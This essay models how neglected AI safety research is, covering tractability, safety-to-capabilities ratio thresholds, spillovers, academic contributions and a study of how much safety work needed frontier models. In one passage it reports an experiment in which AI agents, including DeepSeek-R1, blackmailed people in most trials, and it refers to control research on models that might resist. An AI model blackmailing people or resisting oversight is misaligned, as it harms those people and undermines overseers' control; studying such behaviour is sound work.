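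How much does solvability vary in practice? *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that, if returns are logarithmic, it varies less than people think. Take as a baseline a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10%, and most problems that anyone can solve in theory are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost certain to fall at the next doubling, and such opportunities are rare. If the argument works, solvability will seldom cancel a difference of several orders of magnitude in importance or neglectedness. (Estimating solvability from a doubling does understate what one person adds, as a commenter on *Against neglectedness* showed with an example about cash transfers.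 With logarithmic returns the understatement is about 31% for every problem, so the ranking survives.)

The essay allows for exceptions. Some problems have constant returns, like hauling away a pile of rubbish. Others may be impossible, or nobody may know how to approach them, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation. One commenter linked this last exception to AI, citing Rob Bensinger's account of the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment group. The view was that nobody had a promising approach to the core problem. If that is right, a small headcount is weak evidence that another researcher would achieve much. Many alignment researchers would reject that view, and the headcount doesn't show who is right.

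### Problems that pay off only when solved

Some problems yield almost no benefit until they are fully solved. *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines, cold fusion and friendly AI as possible examples. If a breakthrough requires a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so each hour contributes equally to the result. Diminishing returns and the number of people who have already worked on the problem are then largely irrelevant.

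Cotton-Barratt had already modelled a version of this problem in which nobody knows how much work the solution requires. Suppose solving it could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with equal probability for each tenfold step. There are four such steps, so each has a 25% chance of containing the solution. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years takes ten times as much work as going from 1,000 to 10,000 and offers the same chance of success. Judged from the start, an extra year of work is therefore a tenth as likely to solve the problem after 10,000 researcher-years as after 1,000. Cotton-Barratt then allows for the fact that people who have reached 10,000 without a solution know that the problem requires more work than that. This correction reduces the difference in this example from tenfold to about 6.7-fold.

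So people who start work early on an all-or-nothing problem can still expect to achieve more than those who join later, as long as they don't know how hard the problem is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) used this model to derive a formula that resembles the three-factor framework. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* thought it significant that neglectedness had appeared in a model that wasn't designed to produce it.

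However, a commenter on the 2022 essay on tractability described logarithmic returns as something to assume when one knows nothing about the structure of a problem and to drop when one knows more. The commenter's example was a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Early spending may also attract later spending, which would restore some of its value.

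In another exchange under *Against neglectedness*, a reader defended headcounts by arguing that in a crowded field, someone else would probably have done your work. The reply was that this depends on how full the field is. A newcomer is harder to replace in a field that is one-third full than in one that is half full, even if the first has far more people.

The reply holds under certain conditions. Suppose one field has filled 10,000 of 30,000 useful positions and another has filled 500 of 1,000. If people choose positions at random, a newcomer has a two in three chance of finding an empty one in the first field and a one in two chance in the second. If every position does equal good, the newcomer can expect to achieve more in the larger field. If solving each problem would do the same total good, a position in the larger field is worth a thirtieth as much, and the newcomer can expect to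 achieve far more in the smaller field. In both cases, the number of people in a field should be compared with the number the problem needs, and the size of AI research is at best a rough guide to that.

### When a field is too small

In a very small field, an extra worker may achieve less than in a somewhat larger one, which is the opposite of what the argument from diminishing returns predicts. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents bred as food for pet snakes. He at first thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on these issues, but later saw a drawback as well. A newcomer has to build up the knowledge from scratch, found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and win support for a cause that people have never heard of. An extra worker may achieve very little until somebody has done this groundwork.

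One reader responded that solvability already covers this, since a small increase in resources solves little of the problem. Šimčikas agreed that the equation is still true by definition but found it confusing for new causes, where he preferred to think directly about what he could do. He also called his point a minor argument and said the value of learning about a new cause could outweigh it. Another reader noted that the size of the contribution matters, because a large investment may cover the set-up costs when a small one would not.

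AI safety as a whole seems to have passed this stage, since it has many organisations and training programmes. In the parts of the field where only a few dozen people work, new researchers may still have to build the institutions first.

A single headcount also doesn't show which inputs a field lacks. *A formalization of negelectness* [sic] treats output as a product of labour and capital. In its example, a malaria-net programme has 10 units of labour and 100 of capital, while a climate programme has 30 of each. The malaria programme has more resources in total, yet one more unit of labour adds 158 units of output there and only 50 in the climate programme. One more unit of capital adds about 16 units of output in the malaria programme and 50 in the climate programme. Similarly, if a safety field had plenty of money but few experienced supervisors, an extra supervisor would add much more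 than an extra donor, and the field's share of AI papers would not show this.

Researchers are also not interchangeable. *Against neglectedness* claims that a few people doing abnormal things solve a disproportionate part of most problems, so a person's fit with a cause may matter more than the cause's size. 80,000 Hours accepts much of this, and replied that personal fit can make a difference of up to 100 times in its framework. If returns are logarithmic, that is the same as the gap between joining a field of 100 people and one of 10,000.

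### Why other people stayed away

Even if every field had logarithmic returns, small fields would not necessarily be the best ones to join. Suppose a is ten times as large in one field as in another, and well-informed funders who want to do the most good divide 1,100 researchers between the two fields. They will put 1,000 in the first and 100 in the second, because a/R is then equal in both. A newcomer therefore achieves the same in either field, even though the second is a tenth the size of the first.

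An extra researcher can achieve more in the larger field when funders send more people to the field with the larger a, but too few. If a is a hundred times as large in one field and funders give that field only ten times as many people, an extra researcher achieves ten times as much there as in the smaller field. Joining the smaller field would then be the wrong choice, even though returns diminish in both.

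The rule works when fields differ in size for reasons unrelated to how much good more work would do. *Neglectedness is not enough* says the rule should be used only when the neglect has a cause independent of the problem's relevance and tractability. The same difficulty came up in the exchange under *Against neglectedness*. One participant granted that neglectedness roughly tracks the value of joining a field, other things equal, but then withdrew the claim because people sensible enough to choose the best problems within a cause would presumably choose the best causes too. On that assumption, a field's being crowded would be a sign that it is worth joining. Another participant answered that people think about the two choices very differently, and are more rational when they choose within a cause than when they choose between causes. That seems right for charity, where many donors never compare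 causes. It is less clear for researchers, who do compare fields, though often with salaries and publications in mind.

Comparing safety with a larger field can't show whether the neglect has such an independent cause, because almost any field is small compared with some other field. Safety's share of papers already varies about fourfold with the choice of parent field, and it would be tiny if the parent field were all of science. A comparison is useful when someone is choosing between the options compared. A doctoral student deciding between safety and capabilities has a reason to compare those two, but a donor deciding between AI safety and malaria has little use for the number of people who work on image generation.

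The choice of a field's boundary can distort an estimate as much as the choice of neighbouring field. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an August 2025 essay on calculations with the framework, repeats 80,000 Hours' warning against combining the importance of a broad problem with the number of people working on a narrow one. With logarithmic returns, leaving out nine-tenths of the relevant researchers makes one more researcher look ten times as valuable. The essay still defends back-of-the-envelope calculations as a way to clarify a problem and prompt better discussion, which is a more modest role than ranking the world's problems.

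AI safety could plausibly be neglected for a reason unrelated to how productive the research is. A company that sells AI earns money from what its systems can do but bears only part of the loss when they harm other people, so it has a reason to underinvest in safety. If that were the main cause, one might expect universities to devote a larger share of their work to safety than companies do. In the count of generative AI papers at eleven institutions, companies devoted a slightly larger share to safety, though their secrecy about capabilities research probably inflates that share.

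## Does safety research have to keep pace with the rest of AI research?

If people have to learn how to make AI safe before it becomes dangerous, the speed of capabilities research determines how much time they have. When capabilities advance quickly, safety researchers may run out of time for work they could have finished under slower progress. This is the strongest reason to care about the ratio of safety to capabilities work.

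Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after another C* units of capabilities work, and that making it safe takes another S* units of safety work. If the world does c units of capabilities work a year, the danger arrives in C*/c years. Safety researchers who do s units a year will have done s × C*/c units by then. They finish in time if

s/c ≥ S*/C*.

The right-hand side is the required ratio. If S* is 1,000 and C* is 10,000, the world needs one unit of safety work for every ten units of capabilities work. At a ratio of 3 to 97, it would reach dangerous AI with only 309 of the 1,000 units done. Doubling both fields wouldn't help, because dangerous AI would arrive in half the time and safety researchers would still have done only 309 units.

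So a larger parent field makes the world less safe in this model. It may also make an extra safety researcher more valuable, depending on what one believes about the required ratio.

### Judging a project by its ratio

A short online post from 2022 used a condition of this kind to work out when safety researchers should worry about accidentally advancing capabilities. Suppose the world has s units of safety work and c units of capabilities work, and a project adds s_i and c_i units to them. The ratio of safety to capabilities work becomes (s + s_i)/(c + c_i), which is higher than s/c exactly when s_i/c_i is higher than s/c. A project therefore helps if its own ratio is higher than the rest of the world's.

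The post's example was a project that is half safety and half capabilities, in a world that puts 3% of its effort into safety. If that world has 30 safety researchers and 970 capabilities researchers, and the project adds five of each, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers rises from 0.0309 to 0.0359. Without the five extra capabilities researchers it would have risen to 0.0361, so they cancel only about 4% of the gain. The post concluded that in such a world the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about contributing to capabilities and a bit more about contributing enough to safety. It made exceptions for people who might contribute a lot to capabilities, for example by pursuing dangerous ideas outside the usual methods or by starting a trend towards riskier research.

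Gooen and Shovelain proposed a much stricter rule in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). They compared how much research is still needed for a "friendly" AI, one with values that humans would favour, and for a general AI of any kind. If friendly AI needs 2,000 more units of research and general AI needs 200, each unit of general AI research has to come with at least ten units of friendly AI research. A rat simulation that produced six units of friendly AI research for each unit of general AI research would then do net harm, while a mathematics paper that produced eleven would help. The half-and-half project produces only one, so it falls far short of this standard.

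The two rules differ because Gooen and Shovelain compare a project with what the problem requires, and the 2022 post compares it with what everyone else is doing. Suppose the rat simulation produces six units of friendly AI research and one of general AI research. If the rest of the world does friendly and general AI research in a ratio of 3 to 97, the world will have done about 6 units of friendly AI research when general AI arrives. With the simulation, the total will be about 12, which is better than 6 but far short of the 2,000 needed.

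A project decides the outcome only if the world would otherwise have fallen just short. The rest of the world's ratio is then very close to the required one, so the two rules give the same answer. This is why one reply to the 2022 post proposed comparing a project with everyone else's total contributions over time, giving most weight to the futures in which the project would make a difference. If the world only just solves the problem, it may do so by turning sharply towards safety later. Suppose the work from now until dangerous AI splits 30 to 70 in such a future. The half-and-half project still helps, but a project with one unit of safety work to four of capabilities work does harm, even though its ratio is far better than today's 3 to 97. Anyone who expects such a turn should therefore be more careful about capabilities work than if they compared projects with today's 3%.

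### The value of one more safety researcher

Nobody knows the required ratio, so the chance of success is the chance that it lies below s/c. One more safety researcher raises s/c by 1/c. The gain in the chance of success is therefore

f(s/c) × 1/c,

where f is the probability density of the required ratio.

Suppose the required ratio is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lower limit L and an upper limit M. This is a uniform distribution. Its density is 1/(M − L) everywhere, so the gain is

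1 / ((M − L) × c).

If the parent field is ten times as large, an extra safety researcher is worth a tenth as much. That value doesn't depend on how many safety researchers there already are, so there are no diminishing returns within the range.

Someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude might instead give equal probability to each tenfold step, as Cotton-Barratt did for problems of unknown difficulty. This is a log-uniform distribution. Its density at s/c is 1/(ln(M/L) × s/c), and c cancels:

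1 / (ln(M/L) × s).

The value of a newcomer is inversely proportional to the size of the safety field, as it was with logarithmic returns, and no longer depends on the size of the parent field. In the table, the safety field has 1,000 people and the required ratio is somewhere between 0.001 and 1.

| Belief about the required ratio | Capabilities researchers | Chance of success | Gain from one more safety researcher |
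|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32,000 | 3% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Uniform | 320,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 320,000 |
| Log-uniform | 32,000 | 50% | 1 in 6,900 |
| Log-uniform | 320,000 | 16% | 1 in 6,900 |

The chance of success falls in both cases when the parent field grows, so people are right to worry about a small ratio. But that growth doesn't make an extra researcher more valuable in either case.

Under some beliefs about the required ratio, growth in the parent field can make one more safety researcher more valuable. Let s be the number of safety researchers, and let g be the probability density of the required ratio on a logarithmic scale, measured at the world's current ratio. The gain from one more safety researcher is always g/s. Growth in the parent field lowers the world's ratio, which raises g only if it brings the ratio closer to where the required one probably lies. If beliefs follow a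 bell curve on that scale, g rises only if the world's ratio starts above the peak, which means that safety research is already more likely than not to succeed. People who cite the 3% in alarm usually believe that it is more likely to fail. On their view, further growth in capabilities research leaves safety further from the level it needs and makes one more researcher even less likely to change the outcome.

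The 2022 post assumes log-uniform beliefs about the amounts of work required, but claims that a linear increase in s/c gives a linear increase in the chance of safe AI. That would be true if the required ratio were uniformly distributed. If it is log-uniform, the chance rises with the logarithm of s/c, so going from 0.03 to 0.06 helps as much as going from 0.06 to 0.12. (The claim is still wrong if S* and C* are separate log-uniform quantities. If one is a fixed multiple of the other, the required ratio is known and the chance jumps from 0 to 1 when s/c reaches it. If they are independent, their ratio isn't uniform either.) The mistake doesn't affect the rule for judging projects, which needs only that a higher ratio is better. It matters a lot for neglectedness, because a newcomer's value depends on c in the linear version and on s in the logarithmic one.

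### Choosing between safety and capabilities jobs

Under the same model, someone who could work in either field has a fairly clear reason to choose safety. One more safety researcher raises the ratio s/c by 1/c, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about s/c². The first effect is c/s times as large as the second, so at 3 to 97, it would take about 32 more capabilities researchers to offset one more safety researcher.

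If a graduate turns down a capabilities job to work on safety, about 97% of the benefit comes from the safety work and 3% from staying out of capabilities. A graduate who turns down the same job to become a dentist achieves only that 3%, or less if the company hires someone else. Similarly, a recruiter who persuades a capabilities researcher to switch to safety achieves only 3% more than one who finds an equally good safety researcher outside AI. These figures depend on safety's share of AI researchers. If half of them worked on safety, staying out of capabilities would matter as much as joining safety.

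The advice is harder to apply to jobs that mix safety and capabilities work. In an online exchange about jobs at OpenAI, one participant defined a genuine safety role as one in which any qualified person would increase safety faster than capabilities, and thought the company had practically none. That definition requires a ratio of safety to capabilities work above 1. Under the 2022 model, the ratio only has to exceed 0.03 if safety makes up 3% of AI research. A job that produced one unit of safety work and ten of capabilities work would therefore pass, though the capabilities work would cancel about a third of the benefit.

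Counting an employee's hours isn't enough to find the ratio of a job, however, because a strong safety team may help its company win customers and investors, and rivals may respond by moving faster. Anthropic's chief executive describes a version of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards good safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Someone deciding whether to join such a company should include that acceleration in c_i, and it could easily be larger than anything the employee does directly.

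### When a better ratio doesn't help

One reader of the 2022 post objected that if the average participant does a lot of harm, a participant who does a little harm is still not doing good. This doesn't follow in the model, where the world will do C* units of capabilities work anyway. A project that does some of that work early brings the date forward, which matters only because it leaves less time for safety work. The objection is sound if time is valuable for other reasons. For example, legislatures take years to act, and some research can't go faster with more people because each step depends on the one before. Someone who thinks that safety research has almost no chance of succeeding may prefer to delay all AI research, including projects with an excellent ratio, in the hope that something unexpected happens.

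Another reader thought that the world could still fail with 100 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, because 100 capabilities researchers might cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers found a way to prevent it. This is compatible with the model, since the required ratio could be above 100. (Gooen and Shovelain used 100 in one of their examples.) But it is a reason not to treat a higher ratio as a goal in itself. The same reader observed that safety research sometimes shows only that a system isn't safe to build, and other people can then build it anyway.

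The objection also gives reason to doubt that safety work can be measured as a total. Adding it up makes sense if each result removes part of the problem. If most results turn out to be irrelevant to the systems that companies eventually build, the total could reach S* without producing any safety methods that work.

Gooen and Shovelain had also listed an assumption, shared by the 2022 post, that whichever threshold is reached first settles the outcome permanently. A commenter on their paper called this its most controversial assumption and hoped it was false. If people have a long time to work with a general AI as it develops, they can keep doing safety research after the supposed deadline, and a race between two thresholds is a poor description of what happens.

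All these models also assume that capabilities researchers carry on as before when safety improves, which may be wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. AI companies might likewise respond to better safety methods by releasing more powerful systems.

An economic model of this response shows how far it could go. Let S be the safety work available to a company and C the level of capabilities it chooses, and let the chance of survival be e^(−C/S), which again depends only on a ratio. The company values survival at C + k and a catastrophe at zero, so k measures how much it prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. It does best by choosing C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. The chance of survival is then

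e^(−1 + k/S).

If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the company raises C in step with S. If k is 1, which is closer to what one would expect of most people, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, from 61% when S is 2 to 47% when S is 4.

That result depends on the company always wanting more capabilities. The model's author expects a different pattern when the benefits have a ceiling, as they do with aeroplanes. If planes had remained as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would have flown, and fewer people would have died in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work saved lives. The author didn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI, and the paper counts can't show it.

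### Slowing capabilities research

The ratio of safety research to other AI research can rise because safety research grows or because other research shrinks. The general idea is older than the models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called it differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangers of other technologies. He thought nobody could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people could influence how fast technologies arrived and perhaps in what order. According to *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole.

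Applied to AI, differential technological development seems to favor more safety research and slower capabilities research, but this isn't obvious. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it could help reduce the risks from others, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now agree. He gives other examples of technologies that informed people classify in opposite ways, such as missile shields, which protect a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. He also finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans, pointing out that a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

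Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed a version of the principle in 2023. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that discussing safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, because the company's best safety work came from its most capable models, but adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Altman was writing about progress, which shares of papers or staff don't measure. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* later cited the statement to criticize his push for a huge expansion in the supply of AI chips. More chips would help safety researchers, but they would also speed up capabilities research.

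In the threshold model, halving c helps exactly as much as doubling s. Under the log-uniform beliefs in the table, either would add 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If 1,000 people work on safety and 32,000 on capabilities, doubling s means recruiting 1,000 researchers, while halving c by headcount means moving 16,000 people to other work. Recruitment looks far easier by that measure, but a government could also slow capabilities research without moving anyone, by limiting computing power or requiring tests before each larger training run.

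More recent models distinguish slowing down from raising the safety share. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) replaces the single deadline with a hazard rate, the chance each month that humans irreversibly lose control over AI, given that they haven't yet. Part of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and part comes from training a stronger one. If the hazard adds up to H over a period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the paper's example, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that probability is 75% over a period of full-speed progress to AI that outperforms top human experts, so H is about 1.39.

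Safety research lowers the hazard, but a larger safety share speeds it up only modestly in these models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), half of the learning grows with the square root of the safety share and the other half doesn't respond to it. If the share is m times its original level, the speed of learning is multiplied by

½ + ½√m.

Quadrupling the share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same figure. If each level of capability took four times as long to reach, while the share and the productivity of safety research stayed constant, there would be time for four times as much learning. Slowing down would then add much more safety knowledge than quadrupling the share, but it would also mean spending longer with models that might already be dangerous.

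Under that paper's assumptions, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. If that year came before the period of rapid progress, and nothing went wrong in the meantime, H would fall from 1.39 to about 0.5 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 39%. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a unit of safety research removes.

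How much a slowdown helps safety research also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to advance alignment.

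*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a related reason for slowing down. The paper notes that much safety research consists of testing existing systems for dangerous abilities. When companies race, each level of capability lasts for a shorter time, so researchers learn less about it before the next one arrives. Hiring more people can only partly make up for this, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But waiting for more capable models also has a drawback. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for the possibility that a technology's harms become harder to mitigate as its scale grows, which would favour slowing down earlier.

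The New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for AI companies to agree on a pace, with independent verification, until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. Judging this would require a common unit for the two kinds of progress, which nobody has. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a clearer point, in principle, at which to end a slowdown. With diminishing returns to alignment research, another year of delay eventually removes less risk from AI than it adds from other dangerous technologies that AI might have helped to control. Finding that point in practice would require estimating both risks.

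A single company can't change the world's ratio much by slowing down alone. If it does a tenth of all capabilities research and halves that work, c falls by 5% and the ratio rises by about 5%, or by less if rivals take over the abandoned projects. Amodei's proposal therefore starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and then to international coordination. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

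## Does other AI research count towards safety?

Calculating safety's share of AI research requires classifying every project as safety or something else, and in the models so far, the two kinds of work proceed separately. In practice, each affects the other, and economists call these effects spillovers. An academic who makes image classifiers less fragile may help safety researchers without knowing about them, and a safety team that gets a chatbot to follow instructions also improves its company's product.

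Let s be the number of dedicated safety researchers and c the number of all other AI researchers. Let b be the average spillover from one of the others, as a fraction of what a safety researcher contributes. Effective safety effort is then

s + bc.

Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers (s) and 50,000 other AI researchers (c), and each of the others advances safety 2% as much as a safety researcher does (b). The others then contribute as much as 1,000 safety researchers, which doubles effective effort to 2,000. With logarithmic returns, one more safety researcher achieves half as much as if only the 1,000 safety researchers counted.

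The spillover can also be negative. Other researchers may replace models that safety researchers have learned to inspect with a kind that nobody understands, so safety researchers have to redo old work. If b is −1%, effective effort falls to 500, and one more safety researcher achieves twice as much as you would estimate from the headcount. At −2%, the other researchers cancel out all the safety researchers' work, and the logarithmic formula stops making sense.

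A tiny b can matter this much only because safety's share is small. If the same 1,000 people worked alongside 4,000 others, their share would be 20%, and a spillover of 2% would add just 8% to their effort. So a headcount of safety researchers is least reliable as a measure of safety effort when safety's share is very small, as the people who cite that share say it is.

The size of the parent field now also directly affects a newcomer's value, though often in the opposite way from what people expect. If b is 2% and c doubles to 100,000, safety's share halves, but effective effort rises from 2,000 to 3,000, so a newcomer achieves a third less than before. In this model, growth in the rest of AI research makes an extra safety researcher more valuable only if b is negative.

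### How much academics contribute

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) tries to estimate how much academic research contributes to AI safety. Leech had become convinced that safety was the best thing to work on, partly because of figures like 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate that fewer than 100 people worked on it. He came to think these figures were too low because they left out academics in neighbouring areas. He defined safety as anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what humans can.

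He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. To find how much of their work was relevant, he used four fractions: the part of AI research that is on capabilities (C), the part that is on the safety of current systems (S), the part of capabilities research that overlaps with the safety of current systems (CS), and the part of that short-term safety work that also helps with AGI (SL). The relevant part of academic AI research is then

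(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

With made-up values of 95% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the formula counts just under 1% of the work as relevant, or about 880 people in a field of 90,000. Leech then discounted adjacent work by 80% relative to work aimed directly at AGI, which would leave the equivalent of about 175 dedicated researchers. Only 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for specialists, since late 2018, and he knew of 37 of them who worked full-time.

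The whole estimate depends on SL because it multiplies both terms. For someone who thinks that the safety of current systems has nothing to do with the safety of AGI, SL is zero, and so is the academic contribution. Leech thought that at least some of the work would carry over, and concluded that academics contributed at least as much as the dedicated community, to within an order of magnitude. He was confident that the contribution was notable but warned readers not to trust the model's averages. Hilton later adapted the method for his own headcount and got a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents in technical safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) repeats the argument, giving transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning as examples of adjacent topics.

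The main objection came from a reader in the essay's comments, who gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. The reader thought it more likely that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else seldom help with the core problems. They guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would imply a discount much larger than 80%. Leech's own examples give the objection some support. He listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, such as methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour, then named two results from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant.

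For someone choosing a career, the disagreement changes the estimate of their impact far less than the uncertainty about how many people to count as dedicated researchers does. If the dedicated community does 70% of the work, total effective effort is 1/0.7, or 1.43, times its own. With logarithmic returns, a newcomer then achieves 70% of the estimate based on the dedicated headcount alone. If academics contribute exactly as much as the dedicated community, the figure is 50%.

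Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but observed that nearly every cause benefits from adjacent work. His organisation gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Spillovers should therefore lower AI safety's priority only relative to causes that receive less outside help in proportion to their size. Todd thought that AI safety probably does look less neglected than before when compared with climate change, but maybe not when compared with other very small fields. Leech himself doubted that his estimate changed the cause's priority, since safety was still tiny beside the investment in capabilities. (By his own argument, though, that investment is where some of the extra safety work comes from.)

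A single discount also hides large differences between topics. A reader who was helping hospitals adopt AI for radiology said that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems robust, and that Leech had underestimated industry by leaving it out. The same reader thought over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions was of very little use for understanding how the models work, because most of it aims to increase users' trust. Georgetown's broad count of safety papers includes both topics.

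Leech expected universities to do more safety work over time and perhaps eventually to dwarf the dedicated community. His numbers are harder to check, but this forecast has held up so far. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, as saying that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently, and reports that safety research is now gaining traction. Safety papers also make up a growing share of papers at the main machine learning conferences, and most of those from 2026 had no traceable link to the dedicated community.

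### Does safety research need the newest models?

Capabilities researchers may also help by building the systems that safety researchers study. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. It argued that safety research has to be done on "frontier" systems, the most capable of their time, and therefore needs an organisation that can work with large models while giving priority to safety. OpenAI has similarly claimed that its best safety work came from its most capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, wrote in *Time*, also in 2023, that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment and of people's understanding of what happens inside the models, a view that implies building stronger models mostly widens the gap.

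A 2026 study tested how far safety research has depended on frontier models. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical safety work. The author used a language model to judge whether each one's central result needed a frontier system, and 477 had enough evidence to score.

Only 13 results, or 2.7%, depended on frontier models. One was a method in which OpenAI's o1, then among the most capable models, reasons about written safety rules before answering. In another 32.9%, stronger models made the work more convincing or realistic, but weaker models would have been enough to establish the main finding. The study included a well-known experiment on blackmail by AI agents in this group because DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, blackmailed people in 79% of trials. The remaining 64.4% needed neither frontier models nor help from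 stronger ones.

Influential papers relied somewhat more on strong models. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% depended on frontier models and 47.9% were helped by stronger ones. Reliance varied even more by topic. Stronger models helped with 62.5% of the work on evaluating AI systems, while all 43 theoretical papers and 86.5% of the research on how models work internally could do without them. Dependence on frontier models was highest, at 8.9%, in research on monitoring and controlling AI systems that might resist, which is hard to test on a model too weak to resist.

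The classifications are rough. The author labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on five. But all five disagreements were about whether stronger models had assisted the work or made no important difference. Rewording the instructions to favour either side also never raised the share of frontier-dependent papers above 5% in a sample of 100. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that frontier models were rarely essential to the papers in this collection, though the size of the assisted group is less certain.

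Most of the research in the 64.4% still depended on capabilities work. Only 12.4% of contributions involved no experiments on AI models, while the other 52% used models that were smaller, older or more specialised than the frontier. Before 2023, 88% of contributions needed no help from stronger models. That figure fell to 61% in 2023, after capable chatbots had appeared, and has hardly changed since, although the models have improved enormously. This suggests that capabilities research up to 2023 helped safety researchers a great deal, and that the latest models have added less.

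Still, the study describes only what researchers published, so it can't show how much they would have achieved if AI had advanced more slowly. Researchers choose questions that suit the models they have, so an academic with access only to small models will write papers that need only small models, even if other questions matter more. The study also excludes unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably depends most on frontier systems. And a result that didn't require today's frontier models may not hold for future models.

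Suppose Anthropic is right that b is positive. It doesn't follow that faster capabilities research would make the world safer. In the threshold model, where safety researchers must do S* units of work before the world does C* units of capabilities work, spillovers change the condition for finishing in time to

s/c + b ≥ S*/C*.

If safety makes up 2% of the effort and b is also 2%, the left side is about 0.04, which is better than 0.02. Increasing c still lowers it, because s/c shrinks and b stays the same. An ordinary capabilities project therefore does net harm in this model, even though it helps safety a little, unless b alone exceeds the required ratio. In that case, enough safety work gets done as a by-product however fast capabilities research goes.

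A company can defend its own frontier work by arguing that it is unusual. Under the 2022 rule for mixed projects, with spillovers included, the company helps if its ratio of safety work to capabilities work is higher than the rest of the world's. The 13 frontier-dependent results do little to show whether a company meets this test, because the test depends on that company's own output and the work it provokes from rivals.

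### When safety research does harm

Safety researchers usually try to get AI systems to do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a cleaning robot that minimises dust. It might throw out dusty valuables or rip open the sofa to reach the dust inside, so nobody can sell it until someone finds a better way to give it goals. Garfinkel sees this as good news, because it gives companies a large incentive to solve some alignment problems before they deploy anything.

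An essay on the EA Forum drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same example. Research that makes the robot saleable but leaves a rarer and much worse failure in place may lead a company to release a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%, and safety research cuts that risk from 20% to 4%. The world then faces a 4% risk from a system that would have stayed off the market without the research. That may be much more risk than the public would accept, since the company bears only a small part of the loss. If the company would have released the system even at 20%, the same research removes four-fifths of the risk.

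According to the essay, the danger is greatest when alignment is very hard, decision-makers don't realise this, and systems look safe until they fail disastrously. If failures become gradually less severe as safety improves, almost any research helps. The essay expected theoretical work to make more difference than practical work, because companies have little reason to do it, whereas they would do practical work such as stopping their chatbots from insulting customers anyway. For the same reason, theoretical work could also do more harm, if it supplied the missing step that made an almost safe system profitable. The essay recommended continuing safety research despite these doubts, because a research programme is easier to stop than to restart. A commenter thought stopping would be harder, because people whose salaries depend on a programme will resist ending it.

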